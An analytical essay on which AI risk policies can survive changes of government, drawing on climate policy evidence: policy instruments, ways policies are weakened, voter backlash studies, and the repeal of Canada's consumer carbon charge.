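# Which AI Risk Policies Can Survive Elections? Evidence from Climate Policy

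## What does it mean for a risk policy to survive elections?

AI risk policy consists of the laws, taxes, spending programmes and legal remedies that governments use to try to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts worked on, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems, loss of human control) and systemic risks (such as upheaval in the labour market). Some of these harms already happen, while others are uncertain but could be severe.

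Most writing on AI risk policy is about which measures would work, rather than whether they would last. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that analysts who consider politics at all usually ask only whether a proposal can pass, and rarely whether it will gain defenders afterwards. If a legislature passes a safety rule and its successor removes it two years later, the rule provides at most two years of protection, and probably less, because firms that expect a rule to vanish have little reason to reorganise around it.

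Climate policy is a natural source of evidence because governments have taxed, regulated and subsidised their way towards lower emissions for decades, through many changes of party. Climate change also resembles AI risk. In both cases, nobody knows exactly how bad the damage will be, much of it lies in the future, and many of the benefits of preventing it go to people in other countries. Jesse Jenkins, an energy researcher at Princeton, points out in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why Carbon Pricing Falls Short* that the gains from cutting emissions in any one place go to the whole world and to later generations, while the region that acts bears the cost in the near term. Those who bear that cost, such as motorists and coal companies, can't charge the people who benefit.

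AI resembles climate fairly closely on these points. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace", and that developers may relocate to escape strict rules. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2014 that even a small chance of climate catastrophe justifies a strong policy response, and Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from an American research institute, extends his argument to AI. The essay places the worst AI scenarios within several years, whereas the greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away, so some climate lessons may not transfer.

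### Four instruments

Governments have four main ways to push firms and households towards less risky behaviour. They can charge for the risky activity, ban or require certain conduct, pay for the safer alternative, or make whoever causes harm compensate the victims.

| Instrument | What the government does | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Charges for each unit of an activity | Carbon tax: a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide | Token tax: a proposed charge on AI use, per token (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) |
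| Mandate | Sets a standard or procedure that firms must follow | Renewable portfolio standard: utilities must generate some of their electricity from renewable sources | The impact assessment that the EU's AI Act prescribes for high-risk systems |
| Subsidy | Pays for something it wants more of | Feed-in tariff: a guaranteed price, fixed for many years, for renewable electricity | Public grants for AI safety research |
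| Liability | Lets victims recover compensation through the courts | Suits in which US cities seek damages from oil companies | Suits by people whom an AI system has harmed |

The first three rows follow a common division in political science. *The Politics of Climate Policy Instruments* (Konisky, 2023) reviews that literature, and most of the work it covers concerns carbon pricing or regulation, with little on liability. The table adds liability as a fourth row because, as Bengio and colleagues note, AI companies are already subject to tort law, under which injured people can sue for compensation. It is unclear whether tort law suits AI, since victims may struggle to trace a harm to a design choice, and responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, and the user.

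Some policies do not fit neatly into one category. Konisky discusses feed-in tariffs as a form of price regulation because the state fixes a price by law. But solar panel owners receive the tariff as a payment, so its politics are mostly those of a payment. Cap-and-trade puts a price on carbon without a tax, since the government limits total emissions and firms trade permits at a market price. The token tax in the *Four Lessons* essay is meant to raise money for a public wealth fund. A tax intended to slow dangerous development would need a different design and would probably meet different opponents.

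### Ways to fail

A measure survives if it stays in force, funded and enforced at roughly its original strength after control of government changes. This is a demanding test, and repeal is only the most conspicuous way to fail it. Kelman (2008), in *How to Sustain Reforms*, describes a pattern that the political scientist Eric Patashnik calls smothering, in which the original reform stays on the books while later policies destroy its spirit. Most of the reforms in Patashnik's book on the subject lost much of their force, often without any repeal. At least seven routes lead to failure:

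- Repeal. Lawmakers strike the measure from the books. Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act, a state law on automated decisions, on 14 May 2026, as LawFuel reported in *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).
- Delay. The duty remains but its start date moves. The replacement law in Colorado has a compliance date of 1 January 2027, and the US Chamber of Commerce has asked for at least twelve months from publication of the final rules.
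- Softer limits. A regulator keeps the standard and lowers the level. In 2025 the US road safety agency announced, in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Key Step*, that it would "reset" the fuel economy programme by leaving electric vehicles out of account when it sets standards. Without them the standard comes out lower.
- Zero penalties. The standard stands and breaking it costs nothing. Congress eliminated the civil penalties for missing US fuel economy standards on 4 July 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*.
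- Defunding. The programme exists and the money stops. In February 2025 the US Department of Transportation cut off billions of dollars meant for electric vehicle chargers, as InsideEVs recounts in *The Feds Just Let Carmakers Off The Hook*.
- Non-enforcement. Officials decline to pursue violations. Colorado's attorney general has indicated that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" of the new AI rules while firms come into compliance.
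- Preemption. A higher level of government overrides a lower one. President Trump warned US states in late 2025 not to regulate AI. Six months later they were increasingly doing so, by the account in Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026), so this one is an attempt so far.

The fuel economy case shows that a measure can lose much of its force while its text barely changes. *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, gives the old penalty as $17 per vehicle for every tenth of a mile per gallon by which a manufacturer's average fell short of the standard. A company that sold 100,000 vehicles and missed by one mile per gallon owed $17 × 10 × 100,000, or $17 million. The same company now owes nothing, although the standard is still in law.

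These routes also differ in how easily a later government can reverse them. A new attorney general can start enforcing a neglected law on the first day in office. A legislature that wants a repealed law back has to assemble a majority again, and restoring a penalty that Congress set to zero takes an act of Congress. The informality of non-enforcement also bothers industry. In the Chamber's letter on the Colorado rules, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that a statement of enforcement priorities binds nobody and gives businesses "nothing concrete to plan against".

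Politicians choose among these routes partly by how much attention they want. Gravey and Jordan, in *Policy dismantling at EU level*, distinguish dismantling that politicians want voters to see from dismantling they would rather hide. A government proud of cutting red tape repeals a policy openly, while one that fears blame may hand it to another arena, such as a lower level of government with a smaller budget. Gravey and Jordan also describe symbolic dismantling, in which politicians announce cuts and commission a review but leave the law unchanged. In the United States, the executive branch can weaken a policy through budget cuts and appointments when Congress will not act.

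Their scheme includes the case where conditions change and politicians leave the rule alone. AI policy seems unusually prone to this. Some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute (computing hardware and processing). Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model's capabilities by using more compute when the model answers questions. A threshold that counts only training compute will therefore miss more and more of what it was meant to catch, without any vote or news coverage.

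A policy can also fail while the party that passed it is still in power. Democrats controlled Colorado's government when the state passed its original AI Act in 2024, and they still controlled it when the state replaced the act two years later. Backlash, meaning organised or electoral opposition that a measure provokes, can influence a sitting government as well as its successor.

### Who pays, who notices, who organises

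The incidence of a tax is who ends up poorer because of it, which can differ from who is legally required to pay it. When a carbon tax raises a fuel supplier's costs, the supplier raises its prices, so motorists and households pay some or most of the tax. How much they pay depends on their alternatives. Jenkins explains that if customers can easily switch to a cleaner or foreign competitor, the firm loses sales when it raises prices, so it has to absorb more of the cost itself. The same reasoning applies to a tax or testing rule on AI developers, whose business customers might in turn pass the cost on to their own customers.

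Cost visibility is how easily voters notice a cost and trace it to the policy. To trace it, a voter must connect the higher price to a government decision, and then connect that decision to a politician worth punishing. A large cost can still be hard to notice. By Jenkins's figures, a carbon price of $10 per tonne would add about nine cents to a gallon of petrol in the United States, which is often the difference in price between two filling stations on the same street. Over a year, before any change in behaviour, it would also add roughly $250 to $500 to an average household's spending. That total is substantial, but most people would never see it added up.

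Policy instruments differ in how visible their costs usually are. Drivers see the effect of a fuel tax in roadside prices, while the cost of a mandate is hidden in the price of a car or an appliance. Governments usually fund subsidies through general taxation or borrowing, and the cost of liability appears, if anywhere, in insurance premiums and product prices. Public choice theory, which treats politicians and lobbies as self-interested, predicts in Jenkins's summary that politicians will prefer to spread costs broadly and indirectly, through the tax base or the hidden expense of compliance.

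People who notice a policy's cost often do nothing about it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more readily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of five companies $200 million a year and gives each of 20 million people a benefit worth $100. The benefits are double the costs, but each company would spend several million dollars to fight the rule, and almost none of the 20 million people would spend an afternoon defending it. Jenkins adds that opposition is strongest from firms whose assets would lose their value under the policy, such as the owner of a coal plant that has no other use. In frontier AI, a handful of companies train the most capable models and would bear the concentrated costs of a safety rule, while most of the people it protects don't know that they are the ones who benefit.

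A policy can change this balance after it passes. In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) set out the idea of policy feedback, in which policies shape later politics by giving people resources and incentives, and by giving them information that affects how they interpret events. A feed-in tariff does both. It gives solar installers money and a motive to lobby for it, and its regular payments remind households with rooftop panels that the government supports them. The classic American case is Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, President Johnson was confident that seniors would mobilise to protect their new benefits. The programme has been a great political success, although it did not spread to other groups as some of its sponsors had hoped.

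Feedback can also create opposition, when a policy angers people who had no reason to organise before. And a payment doesn't automatically create a constituency. Jenkins doubts that households would fight for a carbon tax that returns its revenue to them as a dividend, because the dividend only offsets higher prices and they might prefer to have neither. Safety rules face a harder version of this problem because people receive no payment when a disaster is prevented.

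### Costs now, benefits later

Even a government that sincerely wants to reduce a risk has a reason to abandon its own policy, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Campos, Ginefra and colleagues (2026), in *Institutions and Climate Change*, describe how this happens in climate policy. A government can easily announce an ambitious target. Later it faces the costs, while the benefits are still years away and will go partly to people who don't vote. The government is then tempted to renege, even if its values have not changed.

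Firms that expect a climate policy to be reversed make its reversal more likely. A company that suspects a carbon price will not last avoids expensive clean equipment, which would lose its value if the price fell, and keeps flexible, carbon-intensive equipment. The next government can then drop the policy more easily, because few firms have investments that depend on it and compliance would still be expensive. Campos and colleagues' list of recent reversals includes the American withdrawals from international climate agreements after the 2016 and 2024 elections and the European Commission's retreat from its ban on combustion engines, which did not follow a comparable change of government.

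AI policy faces a similar problem. A rule that requires testing before release delays a product this quarter, but its benefit may be an accident prevented under a later government. A developer who expects the rule to lapse will hire as few testers as possible, which leaves fewer people to lobby for keeping it. Constitutional clauses, independent regulators and other commitment devices can raise the costs of reversing a policy, though Campos and colleagues warn that they "cannot prevent reversal by governments willing to bear those costs".

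### Survival is not merit

A measure can be durable without being good. Patashnik and Weaver propose assessing durability in addition to a policy's other qualities, and a measure can easily do well on one of these and poorly on another.

The simplest way to make a rule last is to write one that burdens nobody. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. A law that only required those companies to keep publishing frameworks would meet little resistance from them and could well outlast several governments. It might still do some good by stopping a company from quietly dropping the practice. But we could learn very little from its survival about how much risk it removed, and the evidence that such practices work in the real world is limited.

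Other rules should not last. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI advances quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly. Waiting may leave people exposed, but acting early may entrench measures that turn out not to work. Campos and colleagues raise the same worry about climate policy, where a government that locks in today's approach may regret it as technologies and costs change. The danger is presumably greater for AI, because major laws take years to write and the best systems improve from month to month. Colorado's replacement of one AI statute with another counts as a repeal in any tally, but whether residents lost protection depends on what the new law requires of companies and how the attorney general enforces it after January 2027.

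## Do voters punish governments for climate policy, and does the instrument matter?

Colorado's Democrats replaced their AI law without having lost an election over it. Governments often retreat early because they expect voters to punish them. Researchers have tested that expectation for climate policy in two ways. Some track many countries over many years to see whether support for a government falls when it tightens environmental policy. Others compare the votes of people hurt by a single measure with those of neighbours it spared.

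The broadest cross-country evidence comes from *Are climate change policies politically costly?* (Furceri, Ganslmeier and Ostry, 2023), which covers 30 countries from 2001 to 2015. It found that market-based measures such as emission taxes reduced support for governments, while emission limits did not. Even then, governments lost support only when oil was expensive, an election was near, the economy relied heavily on dirty energy, or inequality was high and social insurance was limited.

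### How large is the national effect?

The study relies on the OECD's Environmental Policy Stringency index. The OECD scores each instrument from 0 (not stringent) to 6 (very stringent) and combines the scores into one number per country and year. The market-based half of the index covers emission taxes, tradable permits and feed-in tariffs, so it includes both taxes that people pay and payments that solar panel owners receive. The other half covers emission limits and public research spending.

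For government support, the researchers use a score from 0 to 4 that a commercial risk-rating guide derives from opinion polls. Their basic equation is:

support = β × (change in the index that year) + economic controls + country effect + year effect

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as governments in one country always being unpopular. The year effect removes shocks that hit all countries at once, such as a global recession. β then measures the link between tightening policy and a government being less popular than usual for that country. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Furceri, Ganslmeier and Ostry (2021) estimated β at −0.231, so a one-point rise in the index goes with a drop of nearly a quarter of a point on the four-point support scale.

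Furceri, Ganslmeier and Ostry usually describe the result as a 10% fall in support when a country moves from the first to the third quartile of the index. In *Climate policies carry political costs, but those costs can be mitigated* (2024), they put this move at about 1.5 points and equate its effect to losing about 11% of the governing side's vote share in an election year. But no government in the working paper's data moved that far in one year. The largest annual rise was 1.1 points and the average was 0.1. At the estimated β, an average year of tightening lowers support by about 0.02 points, or 1% of its usual level, so most climate measures in the period probably made little difference to national polls.

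A government's popularity could also affect which policies it passes. Only popular governments may dare to pass strict laws, in which case the data would understate how much support those laws lose. Or governments that expect to lose office anyway may be more willing to pass them, in which case the data would overstate the loss. To address this, the study uses an instrumental variable, meaning something that pushes a government towards stricter policy but affects its popularity in no other way. The main one multiplies the number of floods worldwide in a year by the length of a country's coastline, on the theory that a bad flood year creates more pressure for climate action in exposed countries. Across five variables of this type, the estimated loss of popularity is roughly three to four and a half times as large as the ordinary estimate.

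Those larger numbers are uncertain because a country with a long coastline may well have had floods of its own in a bad flood year, and voters also judge governments on flood defences and relief. Furceri and colleagues checked whether their variables had any separate link to support and found none, but the check relies on the ordinary estimate, which they suspect is biased. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size. The data also exclude measures that governments were too nervous to adopt, and they end in 2015, three years before the French fuel tax protests.

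### Do taxes really cost more than limits?

The working paper also breaks the index down by instrument. The table gives the estimated change in support for a one-point rise in each score.

| Measure | Half of the index | Change in support | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All market-based measures | Market | −0.153 | Yes |
| Tax on carbon dioxide | Market | −0.071 | Yes |
| Tax on sulphur oxides | Market | −0.196 | Yes |
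| Tax on diesel | Market | +0.019 | No |
| Carbon dioxide permit trading | Market | −0.039 | No |
| Feed-in tariffs | Market | −0.028 | No |
| All non-market measures | Non-market | −0.066 | No |
| Diesel standard | Non-market | −0.206 | Yes |
| Limit on nitrogen oxides | Non-market | +0.014 | No |
| Public research subsidies | Non-market | −0.050 | No |

Furceri and colleagues attribute the gap between the two halves to how visible the costs are. They think the costs of limits are less visible, partly because limits raise prices only after a delay.

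The gap is uncertain, though. The 95% confidence interval for non-market measures runs from about −0.16 to +0.03, which includes the −0.153 estimated for market-based ones. So the study detected a loss of support from market-based measures and none from non-market ones, but it doesn't show that non-market measures lose less support.

Several results don't fit the visibility explanation either. Diesel taxes, which every diesel driver pays at the pump, did no measurable harm, while diesel standards did. The researchers suggest that the standards are visible because they keep some vehicles out of city centres. But judging by its label, that item in their data appears to track the sulphur content of the fuel, which wouldn't restrict access to city centres. Taxes on sulphur oxides, which few households pay directly, also have a larger coefficient than taxes on carbon. With about twenty regressions,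 one or two of these results may be due to chance.

β varies more with circumstances than with the choice of instrument. It is −0.320 when oil prices are high and −0.029 when they are low, and −0.504 when social spending is low and −0.055 when it is high. The contrast for dirty energy is much weaker, at −0.264 against −0.200. Voters may not notice a fuel tax rise while petrol is cheap, but the researchers warn that they could still punish the government later if prices go back up.

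Evidence from the 1970s oil shocks also suggests that social insurance helps fuel taxes last. According to Campos and colleagues, countries with proportional representation and strong welfare states kept their high fuel taxes after the shocks, but only where trade unions supported the policy or stayed neutral. Countries with winner-takes-all elections cut theirs by 20–40% in real terms over the next decade. All of these countries used the same instrument, so the choice of instrument can't explain why the taxes lasted in some and shrank in others.

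### The people who lose

National averages can't show who changed their vote. For that, researchers have looked for measures that divide otherwise similar people.

Ontario's Liberal government encouraged wind farms, which cut emissions for everyone but brought noise and a changed landscape to nearby residents. *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes 2015) used the placement of turbines as a natural experiment. In precincts with a proposed or operating turbine, the governing party's vote share fell by 4–10% compared with similar precincts without one, and the effect extended about 3 km from the turbines. The policy was a subsidy and imposed no tax or rule on these voters.

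Stokes argues in *Governments who push popular climate policies can be punished* (LSE, 2015) that opponents who live close together can amplify their voice. If the government gives way, a local minority has overruled a national or provincial majority. Ontario later cancelled renewable energy contracts.

In July 2018, Milan's centre-left mayor announced Area B, a weekday ban on older, more polluting vehicles in a zone where 97% of residents live. The people who lost out were scattered across the city. *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,073 car owners in Milan. Owners of the banned cars reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17% of a typical resident's gross annual income.

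The researchers compared owners of diesel cars in the "Euro 4" emission class, which the ban covered, with owners of petrol Euro 4 cars and of newer Euro 5 cars, which it did not cover. People who buy diesels may differ from people who buy petrol cars, so comparing them directly could mislead. Among Euro 5 owners, diesel drivers were 9.3 percentage points less likely than petrol drivers to vote for Lega, the right-wing populist party that led the opposition to Area B. Among Euro 4 owners, diesel drivers were 2.6 points more likely to do so. The estimated effect of the ban is the difference between those two gaps, 11.9 points, before adjusting for age, sex, education and income.

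With those adjustments the estimate rises to 18.3 points, and the average over six versions of the analysis is 13.5 points, in a sample where 24.4% voted for Lega. The same analysis showed no effect among owners of Euro 5 and Euro 6 cars, which were all exempt. The affected owners had not been moving toward Lega before the announcement.

That estimate is probably too high. A replication, *What the Eighteen-Point Green Backlash Measures* (2026), reproduces all the published coefficients but shows that a plain comparison of banned owners with everyone else gives only 2 points, or 8 after adjustment, as the published coefficients also imply. Most of the estimate therefore depends on assuming that Euro 4 diesel drivers would otherwise have avoided Lega as much as the 120 Euro 5 diesel drivers in the sample did. Respondents also had to remember in January 2021 how they had voted in 2019, 2018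 and 2016. An effect in the high single digits is easier to defend, and it would still be large for one municipal traffic rule.

The election was in May 2019, and the ban on Euro 4 diesels began that October. These owners were therefore reacting to a ban that the city had announced but not yet imposed, although their cars may already have lost resale value.

The affected owners had not turned against environmentalism. Colantone and colleagues found that they were as likely as others to buy recycled products and to support climate neutrality by 2050, and somewhat more interested in donating to a local clean-air group. They were also 36 points more likely to say that protecting the environment is more a job for governments and big companies than for citizens, so they seem to have objected to who was paying.

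The mayor's party did not measurably lose votes among owners of the banned cars. Nearly half of the people who switched to Lega came from small parties, and only 3% came from the mayor's Democratic Party. The ban on Euro 4 diesels went ahead on schedule. Milan had only about 34,000 such cars out of 684,000 registered vehicles. If each had one owner who voted, a 13.5-point shift to Lega would be about 4,600 votes. The study cannot show whether the mayor's party won more votes than that from people who liked the cleaner air.

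The political scientist Erik Voeten found a similar pattern with an actual tax. The Netherlands raised taxes on household energy and spent the proceeds on renewable energy subsidies. Renters gained little from the subsidies because a tenant can't easily put solar panels on a landlord's roof. Voeten followed the same people before and after the change. Good Authority's *Is there a green policy backlash?* reports that renters who paid their own utility bills became 6–7 points more likely to vote for the radical right and came to view the Greens less favourably.

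Their views on immigration and the European Union did not shift, according to a summary by PoliSciData. People who struggled with energy costs, including homeowners, moved in the same direction. As in Milan, the estimate covers only people who lost out from the policy, so it does not show whether the radical right gained overall.

Germany is a harder test of the claim that rules avoid backlash, because the contested measure there was a mandate. An amendment to the buildings energy law (GEG) required new heating systems to run largely on renewable energy. *The Electoral Impact of Housing Climate Policy* compares voting in Bavaria and Hesse with voting in Lower Saxony, which had held its state election a year earlier. In the most affected municipalities, the conservative opposition gained 6.5 points and the far right 2.4, while the parties in the federal government lost 2.9. Energy prices were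 also changing sharply in this period, and the comparison between states is meant to separate their effect from the law's. A heating rule can apparently be as visible to voters as a tax if it leaves homeowners with a large bill.

### Compensation

If voters react to their own losses, compensating them should reduce the backlash. This appears to have worked in Milan, where affected owners who received money from the city to replace their cars were no more likely than unaffected owners to vote for Lega.

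This result is consistent with compensation working, but owners had to apply, and it could also reflect calmer or better-informed people being more likely to do so. In addition, when people voted in May 2019, applications had been open for less than two months and only to lower-income households, so many of the "compensated" owners in the survey had probably received nothing yet. Colantone and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

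The evidence from Spain is stronger and concerns a much harsher policy. In October 2018 the Socialist government agreed with unions and employers to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019, and promised €250 million for the affected areas along with early retirement and retraining for miners. Bolet, Green and González-Eguino studied the April 2019 election by comparing the mining municipalities with others in the same three provinces, where support for the Socialists had followed the same trend in earlier elections. Campos and colleagues report the result, which is that the Socialists' vote share rose by 1.8 points more in the mining municipalities than in similar places without closures.

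The Socialist government gained votes in a region after closing its best-known industry, but the circumstances were favourable. European rules were already ending state aid to uncompetitive mines, so the Socialists could present themselves as rescuing communities from a closure that was coming anyway. Fewer than 1,700 jobs were at stake. If individual payments had driven the gain, it would probably have been larger in towns with more miners, but it was not. It was larger in Asturias, where the unions that had negotiated the deal were strongest. Voters may have been responding to local investment, or to the support of a union they trusted.

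Compensation can also be expensive. Once a group knows that the government will pay for its consent, it has a reason to hold out for more. Campos and colleagues cite the German coal phase-out, in which unions secured €40 billion and a timetable running to 2038.

### What people say they want

Surveys let researchers compare many measures at once, although respondents don't have to pay for the measures they support. The sociologist Malcolm Fairbrother and his colleagues asked people in Sweden, Spain, Germany and Poland about 16 climate measures. *Study Shows Why People Dislike Carbon Taxes*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, reports that taxes on carbon and fossil fuels ranked near the bottom in all four countries. Regulations and energy-efficiency standards did significantly better, and subsidies and most bans fell in between.

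But only two measures were less popular than the taxes. One was new nuclear power, except in Sweden, where it ranked in the middle. The other was a ban on selling petrol and diesel cars. The ban is a mandate, but its cost is visible because millions of drivers know they will have to buy something else.

Support for taxes fell sharply when people expected higher bills, and rose when the question described the tax as revenue-neutral, meaning that the government would cut other taxes by the same amount. People who distrust politicians were much less willing to accept any of these taxes. A promised tax cut is worth little to someone who doesn't believe it will happen. Trust may also explain part of the Spanish result, since the unions could vouch for the government's promises.

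### Is it the label or the bill?

These cases suggest that whether a policy is a tax or a mandate predicts backlash less well than whether it imposes a visible, uncompensated loss on an identifiable group. Milan's measure was a ban, Germany's a technical standard, the Dutch one a tax, and Ontario's a subsidy. In each case, a recognisable group could see what they were losing, and some of them changed their vote. Spain's government imposed the heaviest loss of the five but negotiated a settlement first, and it gained support.

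Under this reading, taxes would still do worse than rules on average, but a rule would lose its advantage once its cost was as obvious as a tax's.

One weakness of this interpretation is that researchers tend to study measures that have already caused controversy, so the evidence includes few cases where voters accepted visible, uncompensated costs. The interpretation would be much weaker if other cities introduced bans like Milan's and affected drivers voted as before, or if a well-compensated measure lost votes anyway.

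Researchers can also easily decide that a cost was "visible" after seeing how people voted. In a fair test, someone would rate each measure before looking at the votes, recording how many people lose, how much each one loses, whether the cost appears as a separate item, and whether payment arrives before the election. As they stand, the sulphur and diesel results in the cross-country data are hard to reconcile with the visibility part of the explanation.

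An organised opponent may matter as much as the cost. Lega campaigned against Area B and collected signatures to abolish it. Without such a party, drivers with the same losses might have complained but voted as usual. The four local studies of backlash can't separate the two effects, because a party was ready to benefit in all four.

The most direct test of whether compensation wins voters over would be a carbon tax that returned its revenue to households as a separate payment, with most getting back more than they paid. If voters turned against it anyway, a net financial gain would not be enough to keep their support. Canada's government adopted a policy very close to this.

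## Why were carbon taxes repealed in Australia and Canada but kept elsewhere?

Canada's consumer carbon charge lasted six years, from April 2019 to March 2025, and the party that introduced it also ended it. Australia's carbon price lasted two years, from July 2012 to June 2014, and ended when a new government kept its election promise to repeal it. Both ended even though the governments paid households enough to cover the average direct cost. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, and in 2024 voters in Washington State refused to abolish a carbon price even though it adds to the cost of petrol.

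### Canada's charge and its rebate

Canada's 2018 carbon pricing law created a fuel charge for consumers and a separate price for large industrial emitters. Each applied only in provinces whose own systems fell short of a federal standard. By mid-2023 the fuel charge covered eight of the ten provinces. It started at C$20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, reached C$80 in April 2024 and was due to reach C$170 in 2030.

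Canada's carbon charge of C$80 a tonne added 17.61 cents to a litre of petrol (Government of Canada, *Fuel charge rates*), since burning a litre releases about 2.2 kg of carbon dioxide. That came to C$8.81 on a 50-litre tank, or about C$458 a year for a family that filled one tank a week. Heating a home with 2,200 cubic metres of natural gas a year, at a charge of 15.25 cents each, added another C$336. An Ontario family of four received a rebate of C$1,120 a year in four instalments, which left more than C$320 to cover the charge's effect on other prices.

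The Government of Canada's *Canada Carbon Rebate amounts for 2024-25* (2024) gives averages that include those indirect costs:

| Per household, 2024–25 | Ontario | Alberta | Nova Scotia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of the charge | C$869 | C$1,056 | C$609 |
| Average rebate | C$1,124 | C$1,779 | C$766 |
| Average net gain | C$255 | C$723 | C$157 |

Opponents worked to make the cost visible. Ontario's Conservative premier, Doug Ford, required petrol stations to display stickers that put the charge at 4.4 cents a litre. *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada* (Logg-Scarvell, 2025) calls that figure erroneous, but it matches the official rate for the first year. The stickers left out the rebate, however. Several provinces also challenged the law and lost at the Supreme Court in 2021, while federal Conservative leaders campaigned to "axe the tax".

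The Liberals won the 2019 and 2021 elections with the charge in force. Opinion turned against it in 2022, when petrol briefly passed C$2 a litre. The charge had risen by only 2.2 cents that April, but the political scientist Kathryn Harrison explains in Heatmap's *If Canada Won't Tax Gas to Cut Emissions, Who Will?* that people blamed it whenever the price of petrol rose. This fits the cross-country finding that governments lose support over market-based climate measures mainly when oil is expensive. Support for the charge fell from 56% in 2021 to 45% in early 2025, and among Liberal voters from 83% to 70%.

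In autumn 2023, Canada's federal government exempted heating oil, which many households in the Atlantic provinces rely on, from its carbon tax. Premiers of other provinces immediately asked for the same treatment for natural gas. A government cannot easily persuade voters that a tax leaves them better off while exempting some of them from it.

Justin Trudeau announced his resignation in January 2025. Mark Carney, a long-time supporter of carbon pricing, promised to end the consumer charge while campaigning to succeed him, and signed the order on 14 March, his first day as prime minister. The order also cancelled a rise to C$95 a tonne due on 1 April, as SaskToday's *Carney signs order to remove consumer carbon price* (2025) reports. Carney did not need a vote in parliament because the cabinet could set the rates to zero by regulation. Households received the final rebate starting on 22 April,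 three weeks after the charge ended and six days before the general election, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025).

The Liberals won that election. Donald Trump's tariffs and his talk of annexing Canada dominated the campaign, so the result is weak evidence of how many votes the removal gained them. But the removal took away the issue that Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, had wanted to campaign on.

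British Columbia's own carbon tax, introduced in 2008, had outlasted a change of governing party. Once the federal government stopped requiring provinces to have a consumer carbon price, British Columbia announced that it would abolish its tax on the same day as the federal one, according to KPMG's *Prepare for Carbon Price Changes on April 1, 2025* (2025).

### Why the rebate did not save it

Jesse Jenkins doubted that households would fight for a carbon dividend, and in Canada he was right. One reason is that many didn't know they were getting one. *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys of the same Canadians before, during and after the introduction of the 2019 carbon charge, and of a large sample of Swiss residents, whose government returns much of its carbon tax through lower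 health insurance bills. In both countries, many people were unaware of the rebate or underestimated it.

The researchers then told some respondents exactly how much they received in rebates. This raised support slightly in Switzerland, but in Canada it did not help and may have reduced support, especially among Conservative voters. People's beliefs about the rebate followed their party more closely than their finances. A person who already thinks the tax costs thousands may well find the true rebate disappointing.

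Ottawa tried to make the carbon tax rebate more noticeable. It replaced an annual tax credit with quarterly payments in 2022 and renamed them the Canada Carbon Rebate in 2024. That year it was still asking banks to label the deposits consistently. *What Will We Gain from Axing the Tax?* (Shiell, 2025) cites a January 2024 poll in which only 24% of respondents believed that most people got back at least as much as they paid.

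Whether the other 76% were wrong depends on what counts as a cost. By Shiell's account of the official estimates, at least 80% of households received more in rebates than they paid in carbon charges. But a carbon charge also slows some industries, which lowers wages and investment income. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *A Distributional Analysis of the Federal Fuel Charge* (2024) included those losses and estimated that only about 40% of households gained. The government and the opposition both claimed the report as a victory (CTV News, *Poilievre, Guilbeault claim victory after federal budget watchdog's updated carbon tax report*).

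Shiell, an economist at the University of Ottawa, recalculated the estimates for the median household, because very high incomes pull up the average. Even with lost income included, he finds that at least half of households were better off in four of the eight provinces in 2024–25. In Saskatchewan, the median household gained C$163, and only households earning more than about C$113,000 were worse off.

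Ontario was one of the other four provinces, and about three-fifths of the people covered by the charge live there. Its median household lost C$249, or 0.3% of its income. So it is fair to say that poorer households gained and, as Shiell argues, that the charge did not cause Canada's affordability crisis. But the claim that most Canadians were better off holds only if one leaves out the wider economic effects.

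The people who benefited from carbon pricing didn't defend it. Logg-Scarvell found no specific grassroots campaign for carbon pricing in Canada. *From Rebate to Rate Cut* (Dahir and Shiell, 2025) estimates that repeal leaves the average household in the poorest fifth between C$289 and C$934 worse off in 2026, depending on the province, even after the income tax cut that followed. These households had the most to lose from repeal, but many had never noticed the benefit and so had little reason to organise.

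The finance ministry had little reason to defend the charge either. Households received 93% of the proceeds, and most of the rest went to small businesses, farmers and Indigenous governments. The Parliamentary Budget Officer calculated that the charge widened the federal deficit by C$1.5 billion in 2024–25, because it slightly lowered incomes and therefore income tax receipts. Returning the money made the charge fairer, but it also meant that repeal did not create a budget shortfall.

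### Why Canada kept its industrial price

Carney kept the price on large emitters and promised to strengthen it. In government modelling quoted by the Parliamentary Budget Officer, the two prices together would cut emissions by 62 million tonnes in 2030, with the fuel charge accounting for only 15 million. The fuel charge alone would lower GDP by 0.7%, and both together by 0.9%, so the industrial price would lower GDP much less for each tonne cut.

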